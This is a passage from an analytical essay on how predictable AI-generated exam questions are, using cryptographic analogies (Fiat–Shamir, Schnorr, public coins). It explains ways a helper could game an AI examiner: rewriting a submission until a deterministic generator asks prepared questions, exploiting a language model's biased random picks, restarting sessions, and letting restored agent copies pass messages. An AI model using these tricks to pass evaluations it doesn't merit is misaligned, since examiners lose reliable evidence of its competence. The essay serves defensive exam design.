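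The percentages are also uncertain because they depend on how close two questions' embeddings must be to count as a match. Whatever the threshold, embeddings can't establish whether one prepared answer would pass for both questions.

Some evidence suggests that overlap grows when models produce more. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared the vocabularies of 21 models that were asked to list words starting with a given letter. On average, 74% of the smaller vocabulary in each pair also appeared in the larger one, and among Anthropic's models the figure was 90%. Combining models therefore added little variety. But it is much easier to run out of common words that start with a given letter than to run out of questions about a program.

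In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several AI agents wrote 420 questions to test one another. A human annotator merged questions that posed the same task in different words and had the same correct answer, which is almost how a helper would sort them. This left 346 distinct tasks. Six of the questions were versions of one famous puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Repeats were most common in logic and factual knowledge and least common in creative tasks and current events. The agents had no submission to ask about, so they could reuse famous puzzles, which the hospital's examiner can't do.

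Some models also reuse question templates. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), models wrote questions that challenge an argument, and half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of a few templates. A helper that spots such a template can apply it to every part of the submission, although it still needs a separate answer for each part. Stronger models don't necessarily write more varied questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports that most models' questions about documents were about as diverse as human ones, but GPT-4.1's were less diverse, though clear and correct.

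### Widening the range of questions

An examiner could try to get more varied questions than its model writes by default. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, though mostly on stories, advice and other open-ended requests. Each method's value to the examiner depends on how well it works and whether the helper can use it too.

One popular method asks the model for several candidates at once, each with its probability. This seems no better than asking for a plain list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage on a set of simple questions when it listed up to 100 plain answers to each, and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A helper can easily copy this method and might benefit from it, because the stated probabilities are a first guess at which classes to prepare.

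*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from making the random choices outside the model. For the rota program, the model would first name the decisions that shape a question, such as which part of the program to ask about and what change in circumstances to imagine. It would then list options for the first decision, and a random number generator would pick one. The model would list options for the second decision given that pick, and so on until it could write the question.

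With Claude Opus 4.8 answering ordinary chat requests, about 55 responses produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain list prompting. To match the variety of 256 responses, the method needed 11 times fewer responses than prompts that assign the model a persona, and about 21 times fewer than stated probabilities. These comparisons count only responses of adequate quality. The outside randomness was essential, since variety on chat requests fell by half when the model chose from its own lists. Geng and colleagues didn't try the method on examination questions.

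The helper can copy this procedure too, and it doesn't need the random numbers because it can follow every branch. Four decisions with six options each make 1,296 possible questions, which a strong model could work through before the examination. Eight such decisions make about 1.7 million. Many branches would end in the same class, so the helper would need far fewer answers than there are branches, but it may have to explore many of them to find out which ones do. If the helper's model lists roughly the same options as the examiner's, the method makes preparation more work, but the helper could still prepare for any question.

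Changing the instructions seems to make less difference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. The answers became more varied as measured by embeddings, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, which would hurt a helper who counts on one obvious question. But the share of answers that didn't fit any single idea roughly doubled, so part of the apparent gain in variety may come from vaguer answers.

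A helper that knows the examiner's instructions can use them too. If they are secret, it can generate questions under many plausible instructions, though it will waste some runs on the wrong ones. Switching models has a similar effect. If the examiner picks at random among five public models, the helper can divide its runs among the same five, and its practice questions will have the same mixture of classes as the examiner's. The examiner gains only to the extent that the five models together produce a broader range of questions than a single model does. That difference could be large, judging by the competency questions, or very small, judging by the word lists.

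An examiner could make its questions harder to copy by altering its model and keeping the altered version private. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal weights, which reduced the similarity between models by 3.3% on one writing task and 6.3% on another. These changes are so small that an ordinary copy of the model would probably still predict most of the questions. Further training may have a larger effect. *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers* (2025) reports that a model trained on additional examples produced substantially more diverse questions. A helper couldn't reproduce this result exactly without the examples or the trained model.

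Keeping a private record of past questions takes fewer resources. *League of LLMs* (2025) describes a system that compares each new question with earlier ones and generates another if the two are too similar. This steers the generator away from the questions it tends to produce most often, and a helper that hasn't seen the record can't tell which of them have been ruled out. The examiner has to keep the record secret because a helper with access to it can rule out the same questions and focus on the rest. The examiner should also check that the replacement questions are still good, since a generator that has used up its best questions may produce trivial ones.

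### An experiment to measure the overlap

Researchers could directly measure whether a helper's model can stand in for the examiner's. They would need two comparably strong models, one for each side, and perhaps 50 locked submissions ranging from narrow programs to broad essays. The examiner's model would write 200 examination questions about each submission, in separate runs so that it can't see and avoid its earlier ones. The helper's model would write 1,000 practice questions in the same way, and a strong model's answers to all of them would form the package.

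For every examination question, a grader would then check whether any answer in the package passes. Trying all 1,000 answers on all 200 questions would take 200,000 judgments per submission. Using embeddings to pick the ten most promising answers to each question would cut this to 2,000, and the researchers could grade a random sample of the remaining answers to estimate how many good ones this selection missed. Grading answers measures coverage more directly than comparing the wording of questions. It also handles cases in which an answer suits two questions that have no other answer in common.

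The result would mean little without comparisons, as the dispute about the metaphors showed. The most important comparison is with a second package of the same size, built from fresh runs of the examiner's own model. It would show how well the helper could do if it knew which model to use. A package written for a different submission of the same type could provide a lower limit, because a lenient grader may accept generic answers about rota programs. The researchers should also give the questions to an examinee who has neither understanding nor a package, since the helper needn't prepare for questions that such an examinee passes. The grader shouldn't know which package an answer comes from.

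The researchers should report results for each submission separately before averaging them. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) scored systems that write questions about teaching materials, and the scores for diversity and for coverage of the text varied by orders of magnitude between documents. An average over 50 submissions could hide a group of programs for which the helper can predict nearly every question.

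If the package from the examiner's own model covers 79% of the questions and the package from the other model covers 60%, the helper's chance of having answers to all of three independent questions is 49% with the first package and 22% with the second. The examiner would then benefit a lot from keeping its choice of model secret. If both packages covered 79%, it would gain nothing by doing so.

Building packages from 10, 100 and 1,000 practice questions would also show how coverage grows. If coverage levels off at 70% with the other model's package but keeps rising with the package from the examiner's own model, the missing 30% are mostly questions that the other model almost never asks. A third model might ask them, which the researchers could test by adding its questions to the package.

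## What does a private random seed protect?

The estimates so far assume that the examiner's generator makes random choices, so a helper with a copy of it can learn which questions it tends to produce but not which ones it will produce on the day. A language model normally picks each word by chance from the likely continuations, but developers can set this randomness to zero, and often do to get the same output from the same input. An examiner may want this too, because it makes an exam easier to repeat and to defend on appeal.

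It also gives the exam away. If the hospital's generator has no randomness and receives only the rota program, the program determines the questions. A helper with the same model and instructions can run the generator once, read the three questions and write three answers, and that tiny package has a coverage of 100%. (Models that run on large servers can vary slightly even with the randomness at zero, so a careful helper would run the generator a few dozen times.)

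### Rewriting the submission until the questions suit

A student may have no time to memorise more answers, or the helper may not be able to answer a question itself. The helper can then change the submission instead of adding new answers.

Suppose the answers at hand cover 25% of the questions that the generator might ask. For any one version of the program, the chance that they cover all three questions is 0.25³, or 1.6%. But the helper can rename a function or reorder two steps, which leaves the rotas unchanged, and run the generator again. If each version leads to three freshly drawn questions, the chance that at least one of 100 versions suits the package is

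1 − (1 − 0.25³)¹⁰⁰ = 79%

With 300 versions, the chance of getting a lucky one is 99%. The helper then submits that version, and the examiner sees an ordinary program and an examinee that answers every question.

Real versions of one program would probably prompt similar questions, so the helper may need to try more versions or change more than the names. But it can guide its search by removing any feature that keeps prompting questions the package can't answer.

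### The same weakness in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem for forty years. In many proof protocols, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. The prover first sends a message that commits it to certain values. The verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover must give an answer consistent with both the message and the challenge. A prover whose claim is false can typically prepare for a few challenges but not all of them.

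This requires a verifier who is present to send the challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes that requirement by having the prover compute the challenge. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, gives the challenge as c = H(a, m), where a is the prover's first message and m is the claim. H is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number. A voter can then prove that an encrypted ballot is well formed without waiting for anyone to reply.

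This question generator is deterministic, and the prover can run it privately, trying many first messages until one produces a challenge that suits it. The protocol remains secure because such lucky challenges are extremely rare. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges and a false claim can pass only one of them, a trillion attempts succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. In the hospital's exam, by contrast, one version in 64 is lucky.

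The examiner could make the helper less likely to succeed by luck by asking more questions. With 25% coverage, keeping the helper's success rate below 1% takes seven questions if it can try 100 versions and fourteen if it can try a million. With 69% coverage and a million versions, it takes 50. But longer exams also produce more false fails. If one wrong answer means failing, an examinee that understands its program but gets 5% of questions wrong fails a fourteen-question exam about half the time.

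For the transform to work, the hash must also include everything the prover could still change. Leaving out the claim, for example, produces the weak Fiat–Shamir transform. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that proves it ran a particular AI model, and explains that if the hash is incomplete, a dishonest prover can choose one of its inputs after seeing the challenge. The service therefore hashes the request, the configuration and a commitment to the model's weights before it computes any challenge.

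Such mistakes are common even among specialists. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik report finding them in six systems for proving that a program ran correctly. The systems computed challenges before they had hashed all the values used in the final check. In the simplest case, the final check was the equation αV + β = t. The challenges fixed α and β but not V, so a forger could run the protocol, read off α and β, and set V = (t − β)/α. The researchers used this kind of attack to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed the six systems between October 2025 and March 2026. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), a similar omission in software for confidential payments would have let an attacker create unlimited tokens, though nobody is known to have exploited it.

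An examination that computes its questions by hashing the submission always leaves the package out of the hash. Even if the questions depend on every character of the program, the helper can work them out first and then write the answers. Fiat–Shamir can tolerate a prover who sees the challenge early because a false claim has no good answer to most challenges. But most questions about a rota program have good answers, and a strong helper can find them.

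For an AI examinee, the examiner could try to close this gap by computing the questions from the program and the agent's notes together. Each answer the helper adds to the notes would then change the questions. The helper could no longer look up the questions and answer them, and would have to go back to searching for lucky combinations of program and notes. This works only if the examiner can see everything the agent brings, including anything the helper may have trained into the model, so it can't work for a human's memory.

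Hashing everything may not always be enough. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that a family of practical proof protocols becomes insecure under the Fiat-Shamir transform with any hash function. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to proofs about programs that the attacker has written. He proposes computing the first challenge from the mathematical statement that the program is turned into, rather than from the program's code. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the 2025 result exciting as theory but calls the situations it needs highly contrived and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. An examiner has more reason to worry about a simpler attack, in which the helper tries 100 versions of a program, because it requires no advanced mathematics.

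### How much a seed repairs

The usual fix is a seed, a random number that the examiner gives the generator and that the helper can't learn before the lock. The helper then has to go back to preparing for the most likely questions.

A seed also makes most of the rewriting pointless. In the example with 25% coverage, every version of the program now has the same 1.6% chance of drawing three prepared questions, so trying 100 versions doesn't help. The helper can still look for a version with higher average coverage. If the best of its 100 versions had 35% coverage, the chance would rise to 4.3%, still far below 79%.

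The seed has to be long enough that the helper can't prepare for every possible value. A seed of b random bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so it can select at most 2ᵇ different sets of questions. If the examiner's software uses the minute at which the exam starts as the seed, there are only 1,440 possible seeds in a day. With three questions per seed, the helper has at most 4,320 questions to answer, which a strong model could do overnight. If the helper knows that the exam starts between ten and eleven o'clock, the number falls to 180. A seed of 128 truly random bits is very easy to generate and has too many possible values for the helper to try them all.

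Beyond that point, a longer seed adds no protection. A generator that produces only twelve classes of question can combine them into 220 different sets of three, but twelve answers cover every set. In the earlier example of 1,000 classes whose probability falls as 1/rank, the 100 most useful answers cover 69% of questions however long the seed is.

Some seeds have no effect on the questions. If the seed only controls how the model samples its words and the examiner has set the randomness to zero, every seed gives the same questions. If the examiner writes the seed into the instructions and tells the model to use it, the model may vary its questions or ignore the number. The examiner can check whether the seed changes the questions by doing trial runs with different seeds.

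### When a language model makes the draw

When Ipeirotis and Rizakos reviewed their first round of oral exams, held at New York University in December 2025, they found that a model can be very bad at choosing at random. One part of each exam was about a business case from the course, such as Netflix's recommendations or Amazon's experimental recruiting software. The voice agent had instructions to select one of eight listed cases at random, to vary its selection, and not to default to the first or last item.

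From 12 to 17 December, the agent chose the same case in 6 of 7 exams. The case, which is last in the published list, was about Zillow, a property company whose algorithm bought homes at the wrong prices. The researchers removed it at the end of 18 December. Over the next two days, the agent chose a case about predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams. An equal-chance random choice among the seven remaining cases would have picked it about three times.

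Seven exams is a small sample, but a fair draw from eight cases would pick the same case six or more times only about once in 5,000 tries. For the second run, the chance is roughly one in a million. Ipeirotis and Rizakos attribute the pattern to a bias in how models treat the order of a list, and say it persisted through every change to the instructions they tried. Position alone can't explain it, since the policing case is fifth on the published list. The agent seems to have had a strong second choice, like the models that said "mustard" when they didn't say "ketchup".

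For the spring 2026 exams, the researchers had ordinary code choose the case instead of the model. The code drew a random seed for each session, used it to pick one of the eight cases, and told the agent which to use. Over 37 exams, all eight cases came up, and the most common one came up 8 times, or 22%. A fair draw would give each case 12.5% on average, but in 37 exams it would still give at least one case 8 or more times about half the time.

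A student who prepared only the Zillow case would have been asked about it in 86% of the exams in that first week, while a student who prepared one case in the spring would have been asked about it about 12.5% of the time. But the draw has only three bits, and the eight cases came from the course, so a helper could prepare all of them without knowing anything about the seed. The agent also still made up its own questions about whichever case the code picked, and drawing the case in code doesn't make those questions less predictable.

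### What earlier examinees can pass on

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that "there is no exam to leak" because the agent generates its questions during the conversation. Their students could choose any time in a nine-day window, so those who went first could easily tell the others what they had been asked.

The Zillow case is evidence against the claim. The seven exams in the first week form 21 pairs, and in 15 of them both students got the same case. A student who heard which case one earlier student got would therefore have known the right case about 71% of the time, even though the agent worded its questions afresh for each student. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede the point when they discuss the failure, and note that a predictable case lets students tell each other what to expect.

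The part of the exam about the student's own project also had less variety than the claim suggests. The published instructions from the first round script questions for every student, including what the product's most important metric is, whether a false positive or a false negative is worse, and whether the business would survive a doubling of its AI running costs. Only the question on risk and ethics offered a choice, between two options. A student could have given other students most of these questions word for word. The answers differ between projects, so a borrowed answer would be useless, but a helper that knows the questions can write good answers for each project in minutes.

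The claim holds better for follow-up questions, which depend on what the student has just said. It also holds for the exact wording of questions, but a helper doesn't need to know that.

A fair draw slows leaks but doesn't stop them, because each report from an earlier examinee reveals more of what the examiner's generator produces. After ten exams with a fair draw from eight cases, the chance that the next examinee's case has already come up is 74%, and after twenty it is 93%. A larger set of questions helps only partly. Suppose 37 people take a three-question exam about the same program, and the generator has the 1,000 classes whose probability falls as 1/rank. If everyone reports back, the last examinee has 108 leaked questions to prepare from, and each question they are asked has, on average, a 51% chance of belonging to a class that has already leaked.

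Giving everyone the same seed would be worse, since the first examinee to report the questions would reveal the whole exam. It would at least treat everyone alike, which students care about. More of the New York students complained in the spring than in the autumn that adaptive questions were unfair, because they wanted everyone to face the same difficulty. An examiner can use a common seed safely if everyone sits the exam at the same time. This is hard to arrange for oral exams with human examiners, but a hospital could easily question fifty AI agents at once.

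Students can also get information about the draw by restarting the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos mention that their voice costs included aborted and repeated sessions, which may have had innocent causes. But if each new session draws a new case, a student who has prepared only one can keep hanging up until that case is drawn, which takes eight attempts on average. The examiner should tie the seed to the examinee, so that a restarted exam continues with the same draw.

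### Does the seed have to stay secret?

Computer scientists asked a similar question about interactive proofs in the 1980s. In one kind of proof, the verifier tosses coins in private, so the prover sees its questions but not the random numbers used to choose them. In the other kind, which László Babai introduced, the prover sees every coin toss. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that the two kinds can verify exactly the same claims, even though hiding the coins looks like a big advantage.

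Still, the verifier can't simply publish its coins. *Lecture 15* (Sudan and Oshman, 2009) gives a protocol for proving that two graphs are different. (A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.) The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, it can only guess and is wrong half the time. A prover that sees the coin can answer correctly even when the graphs are the same, so its answers no longer show that they differ.

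Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion replaces the question with one that doesn't need a secret. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, explain how it works for graphs without symmetries. With seven points, each graph has 7! = 5,040 relabelled versions. If the two graphs are different, there are 10,080 versions in total, but if they are the same, there are only 5,040, so the prover only has to show that the list of versions is long.

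To test this, the verifier publicly picks a random hash function with, say, 32,768 possible outputs, and a random target among them. The prover must find a version whose hash equals the target, and give the relabelling that proves it belongs on the list. A longer list is more likely to contain such a version. If the graphs are the same, the prover succeeds at most 15% of the time, and if they are different, at least 26% of the time. After enough repetitions, the verifier can tell which case it is. All the random numbers are public, but the prover can't choose the graphs after seeing them.

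In the hospital's exam, the seed has to be unpredictable until the lock, because until then the helper can still change the program or add to the package. After the lock, the helper can no longer reach the examinee, so publishing the seed doesn't help it. Publication may help the examinee a little, since an examinee with both the seed and the generator could work out the third question while still answering the first.

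Some questions do require the examiner to keep a secret during the exam. The examiner might toss a coin to decide whether to show the agent its own rota program or a copy with one subtly altered line, then ask which one it is. This is the exam's version of the graph question, and it is useless if the agent knows the result of the toss.

Little more about exams follows from the theorem, which covers precisely defined claims and provers with unlimited computing power. "This agent understands its program" has no formal definition, and an agent with unlimited power wouldn't need a helper. The conversion can also create an enormous amount of extra work for an honest prover. Arnon and Rothblum show that this is partly unavoidable if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which most modern cryptography depends. In that case, no general method that treats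 the original protocol as a black box can convert every efficient private-coin proof and keep the honest prover efficient. In an exam, extra work for honest examinees would produce false fails.

The equivalence also depends on the verifier having enough memory. Gezer and Say (2023) note that hidden and public coins differ in power for verifiers with a small, fixed amount of memory. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* reports that even a constant number of hidden coin tosses lets such verifiers check considerably more.

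### Letting the examinee check the draw

A seed that only the examiner knows protects the exam against the helper, but the examinee has to trust the examiner. Suppose an agent understands its program and would pass 95% of the possible sets of questions. An examiner that wants to fail the agent, and has a copy of it, can privately try seeds on the copy until it finds a set of questions that the agent fails. With 50 seeds, it has a 92% chance of finding one. This is the helper's rewriting trick in reverse, and the examinee can't detect it from the questions alone.

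A public randomness beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times for anyone to use, can prevent this. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a beacon in 2013 that released 512 random bits every minute. It signed each release and included a hash of the previous one, so that it couldn't alter old numbers without being noticed.

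The hospital could announce that the beacon's noon value will be the seed. The agent hands in its program at eleven, and from then on the helper can't reach the agent. The examiner's model writes 200 questions about the program, and the examiner publishes a hash of the list before noon, which fixes the list without revealing it. At noon, a simple published rule turns the beacon's number into three positions on the list. After the exam, the examiner releases the list, and anyone can check that it matches the hash and that the rule picks the questions the agent had to answer.

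The examiner could instead feed the beacon's number directly to its language model, but then others could check the draw only if the model gave them exactly the same output. Many companies that run models for customers don't guarantee this, and they retire old models. Drawing from a fixed list avoids the problem because anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

Using a beacon has some drawbacks. The helper learns the seed as soon as everyone else does. If it also has the questions, or can reproduce the list by running the examiner's model, it can compute which ones will come up and pass them to the agent if it can still reach it after noon. The check covers only the draw. An examiner that wants to fail an agent can still fill the list with unreasonable questions, which is one reason to release the whole list afterwards and not just the three questions used.

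The beacon's operator might also know the number early and pass it on. To guard against this, the examiner and the examinee can each contribute to the seed. The examiner picks a secret number before the lock and publishes its hash. The examinee sends its own number at the lock, and the examiner then reveals the secret number. A published rule combines the two numbers with the beacon's value. Neither side could have chosen its number to suit the other's, and a dishonest beacon operator can't work out the seed without the examiner's secret. The examiner learns the seed first, however, and if it dislikes the questions it can claim a technical fault and ask to start again. The rules should therefore require an interrupted exam to resume with the same seed.

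## What does the examiner gain by asking after the submission is fixed?

Once the submission is locked, the examiner can read the finished rota program before asking anything. This seems to give it an advantage over the helper, because the examiner can ask about line 40, and nobody could have predicted that question before the line existed.

But the helper wrote line 40, or at least read it before the lock. A comparable model on the helper's side could already have worked out whatever the examiner's model can work out from the program's text, probably with more time. If the helper wrote the program, it may even have more information than the examiner, because the examiner has to guess from the final version which approaches the helper tried first and why it dropped them. Asking about specific lines stops an examinee from getting by on general remarks about scheduling, but it doesn't make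 the questions harder for the helper to predict.

Once the submission is fixed, the helper can no longer fit the program to the examiner's questions. The text gives the examiner no information advantage, but the examiner may know facts that aren't in it, such as the results of tests it has kept private. It also sees the examinee's answers as they come in, which the helper doesn't.

### A program that can't change

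An unpredictable seed already keeps the helper from searching for a lucky version of the program before the lock. The lock keeps the examinee from changing the program after hearing the questions. Suppose the examiner asks why the program never gives a nurse more than two nights in a row, and the examinee doesn't know. If it can still resubmit, it can delete the rule and reply that the program has no such limit. After the lock, it can't delete the rule and has to explain it.

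A fixed program also gives the examiner something to check answers against. If the agent wrongly says that the program fills the day shifts first, anyone can find the error by reading the code. But this check works best on claims about what the program does. An answer about why the program does something can fit the code and still come from the helper.

### Facts the helper doesn't have

The examiner can also run the program. Suppose the hospital runs it on last year's leave requests, which it has never shared, and finds that the program left one Tuesday night in March without a qualified nurse. The hospital can then show the agent that week's requests and the resulting rota, and ask what went wrong. The helper couldn't have prepared for that particular week.

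The fact only has to stay secret until the examiner asks the question. An examiner that expects the agent to know about the bad week in advance will also fail agents that understand their programs, because they haven't seen the data either. If the question includes the requests and the rota, an agent that understands its program has what it needs to find the cause.

This helps the examiner less if the helper could have found the same kind of failure itself. The helper can run the program on invented leave requests, and it has time for far more runs than the examiner. If a failure happens in one week out of 1,000, a helper that tries 10,000 invented weeks will almost certainly see it, while an examiner that tries last year's 52 weeks has a 5% chance. The helper can then prepare one explanation that covers every such week, for example that a late swap can move a qualified nurse off a night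 shift. Real data help the examiner mainly when they differ from what the helper would think to invent, for instance because most of the night-qualified nurses have children at the same school and ask for the same holidays.

Hidden tests have a similar weakness. If the hospital keeps its test cases private, only the hospital knows which ones the program fails, and it can ask about those failures. But a strong helper may well write a program that passes all the tests, leaving no failures to ask about.

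Asking the agent to predict what the program will do works even if the program is flawless. The examiner makes up a week of leave requests and asks who will work on Friday night. If each of 30 nurses can ask for any combination of the seven days off, there are about 10⁶³ possible weeks, so no package can list the answers. The examiner can find the right answer by running the program, so it doesn't need a model to judge the reply. The agent must not be able to run code during the examination, or it could do the same. But such a question mostly tests whether the agent can follow the program's steps, which it may manage without knowing why they come in that order. A person who understands the program well could also make a mistake when working through it by hand.

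The hospital may also have received rota programs from other agents. It could run two programs on the same week, show the agent both rotas, and ask which difference between the programs explains why a certain nurse gets her Sunday off in only one rota. The helper can write alternative programs and practise such comparisons, but it doesn't know which other programs the hospital has.

The examinee's answers can give the examiner new material, but the examiner gains from it only if its next question depends on what the examinee said. In the demonstration by Church and colleagues, Drake's essay was about an ancient legal device for avoiding the cancellation of debts. In one of his answers he compared it to "corban", a way of escaping obligations to one's parents, and said the essay hadn't drawn this parallel. A helper with only the essay could easily have missed it. The AI examiner praised the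 comparison, but then asked what the argument implied for Jesus's wider teaching on economic justice, a question that a helper could have predicted from the essay alone.

### Commit, challenge and response

Cryptographers can calculate exactly how much it helps to ask last. Schnorr (1990), in *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*, designed a protocol in which a smart card identifies itself by proving to a card reader that it holds a secret number, without sending the number.

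In the protocol, the card and the reader replace every result with its remainder after division by a fixed number, which is 23 in a toy version. The powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters. The card's secret is w = 7, and its public number is h = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by trying all the exponents, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are well chosen and have hundreds of digits.

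An exchange has three steps. The card picks a random number r, say 4, and commits to it by sending a = 2⁴ = 16. The reader then picks a random challenge e from 0 to 7, say 3. The card responds with z = r + e × w, which is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, or a remainder of 3 after division by 11. The reader accepts if 2ᶻ and a × hᵉ leave the same remainder. 2³ is 8, and 16 × 13³ = 35,152 also leaves 8, so the card passes.

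A cheat that knows in advance that the challenge will be 3 can pass without the secret by working backwards. It first picks a response, say z = 5, for which 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9, and then finds a commitment that fits. Since 13³ leaves 12, and 18 × 12 = 216 leaves 9, it sends 18 as its commitment. When the reader sends the challenge 3, the cheat answers 5 and passes.

| Who answers | Commitment | Challenge | Response | 2ᶻ | a × hᵉ |
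|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card with the secret | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Card with the secret | 16 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Cheat that prepared for 3 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Cheat that prepared for 3 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

If the cheat has to commit before it hears the challenge, it can only guess it. Its chance of passing is then one divided by the number of possible challenges, which is 1/8 in this example. Schnorr suggested 72-bit challenges, which lower the chance to about 1 in 5 × 10²¹.

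A cleverer cheat can't prepare for two challenges on the same commitment unless it can also work out the secret. The first two rows of the table show why. The card answers challenge 3 with 3 and challenge 4 with 10, and the difference between these answers is 7, the secret. This works for any two challenges e and e′ with correct responses z and z′, because

w = (z′ − z) / (e′ − e)

where the division, like the rest of the arithmetic on exponents, uses remainders after division by 11. So anyone who can answer two challenges can compute the secret, and a cheat that can't compute it has an answer to at most one. Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, proves a more general version. Any prover that passes more often than a lucky guesser would can be used to compute the secret, though this takes longer the smaller its lead over guessing.

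Damgård also shows that exchanges faked by working backwards look exactly like real ones. A recording of a successful exchange therefore proves nothing to someone who doesn't know whether the challenge came after the commitment. The hospital has the same problem if another hospital sends it a transcript in which an agent answers every question perfectly, because the transcript is good evidence only if the questions came after the lock.

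### Why good explanations don't prove as much

Similarly, in an examination the program is the commitment, the question is the challenge and the answer is the response. But two good explanations don't reveal an understanding of the program in the way that two correct responses reveal the card's secret.

The difference is clearest if the smart card has a helper too. Suppose someone who knows the secret gives an accomplice the commitment 16 and the correct responses to challenges 3 and 4. The accomplice can now pass if either challenge comes up. But it can also subtract 3 from 10 to find the secret, and then answer every other challenge. Two responses to the same commitment therefore can't help anyone pass without knowing the secret, because they reveal it.

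A package for the rota program doesn't have this effect. It may contain one answer about the night shifts and another about swaps without making the agent any better at answering a third question. No theorem guarantees that an agent with two good explanations, or two hundred, can answer the remaining questions. The helper can therefore add as many answers as it likes, and the package's coverage may be far higher than one divided by the number of possible questions.

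An examination also meets the other conditions less fully. Schnorr's reader draws every challenge with the same probability and checks the response with an equation. A question generator is more likely to produce some questions than others, and a person or a model has to judge the answers.

Questions that ask the agent to predict the program's output come closest to Schnorr's challenges. The examiner can draw them uniformly at random from an enormous set and check the answers exactly. If an agent without tools correctly predicts the rotas for several random weeks, we can infer that it is able to follow the program, though a few examples don't prove it. Following the program is also only part of understanding it.

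### Restoring an AI examinee

The cryptographic definition of knowledge relies on a procedure that no card reader can carry out. According to Damgård, a machine counts as knowing a secret if someone could use it to compute the secret efficiently. A hypothetical extractor lets the machine commit, gives it a challenge, and records the response. The extractor then restores the machine to its state just after the commitment and gives it a different challenge. From two correct responses, the extractor can compute the secret.

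In practice, a smart card must never answer two different challenges for the same commitment, because anyone who sees both responses can work out the card's secret. Hao (2017) warns in *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* that a prover may send the same commitment twice if its random number generator fails.

An examiner has no such secret to protect and would like to see as many answers as possible. The examiner can't return a human examinee to the moment before the first question, but may be able to do so with an AI agent. The hospital would save a complete copy of the agent after the submission is locked, ask it a question, restore the saved copy, and ask a different question.

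Putting each question to a separate restored copy of the agent prevents one question from influencing the answer to another. In an ordinary conversation, an early question can contain a term that the agent needs for a later one, or suggest what the examiner is interested in. With restored copies, the examiner could ask one copy why the program fills the night shifts first and another why it fills the day shifts first. If the program fills the night shifts first, an agent that understands it should answer the first question and correct the premise of the second. If both questions came up in one conversation, the contradiction between them would reveal that one has a false premise.

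Restoring the agent also lets the examiner ask many questions under the same conditions. The earlier agent whose package covers 69% of questions gets about 28% of all questions wrong, so it passes a three-question examination 38% of the time if every answer must be correct. An agent that understands its program and gets 5% of questions wrong fails the same examination 14% of the time. If the examiner instead asks 200 restored copies one question each, the first agent gets about 55 questions wrong on average and the second about 10. An examiner that allows up to 30 wrong answers would then misjudge either agent less than once in 10,000 examinations.

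The examiner can also ask the same question several times. If an agent answers correctly in 11 of 20 copies, a single examination would have given a largely random result. Repeating the question helps to avoid both false passes and false fails.

However, every restored copy still has the package. If the package covers 99% of questions, the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong, which is better than the agent with understanding in the example. Asking more copies would measure that error rate very precisely but wouldn't catch the agent, so the examiner would need different questions.

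The method also requires the saved copy to include everything that could affect the agent's answers, such as its notes, its files and the memory of any tools it uses. If one copy can leave a message where the next can find it, the copies are no longer independent. If a copy can contact the helper, the helper can learn the questions and write answers for the remaining copies.

The examiner may be able to restore a model that runs on its maker's servers just by sending it the same text again, but must then trust that the maker hasn't changed the model or stored the earlier questions. Damgård's extractor also reuses the machine's random choices, so that only the challenge differs between two runs. If the examiner can't control those choices, it can repeat each question and compare the averages.

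Finally, the examiner should decide before it starts how many questions to ask, and count all the answers, so that it can't report only the bad ones.

### 247 students and their own code

Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, describe an examination of this kind with human examinees. In spring 2026, an AI system questioned the students of an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel about programs they had handed in. The 247 students took 546 examinations over three exercises. In each, a student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions, alone at a locked-down computer. There was no invigilator, but cameras recorded the room and the instructor checked samples of the recordings.

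The students were allowed to write their programs with AI, and the examination was meant to test whether they understood the code. The examination score made up 75% of the system's grade. The other 25% came from a separate model that reviewed the code without seeing the examination. A third model graded the examination transcript without direct access to the code.

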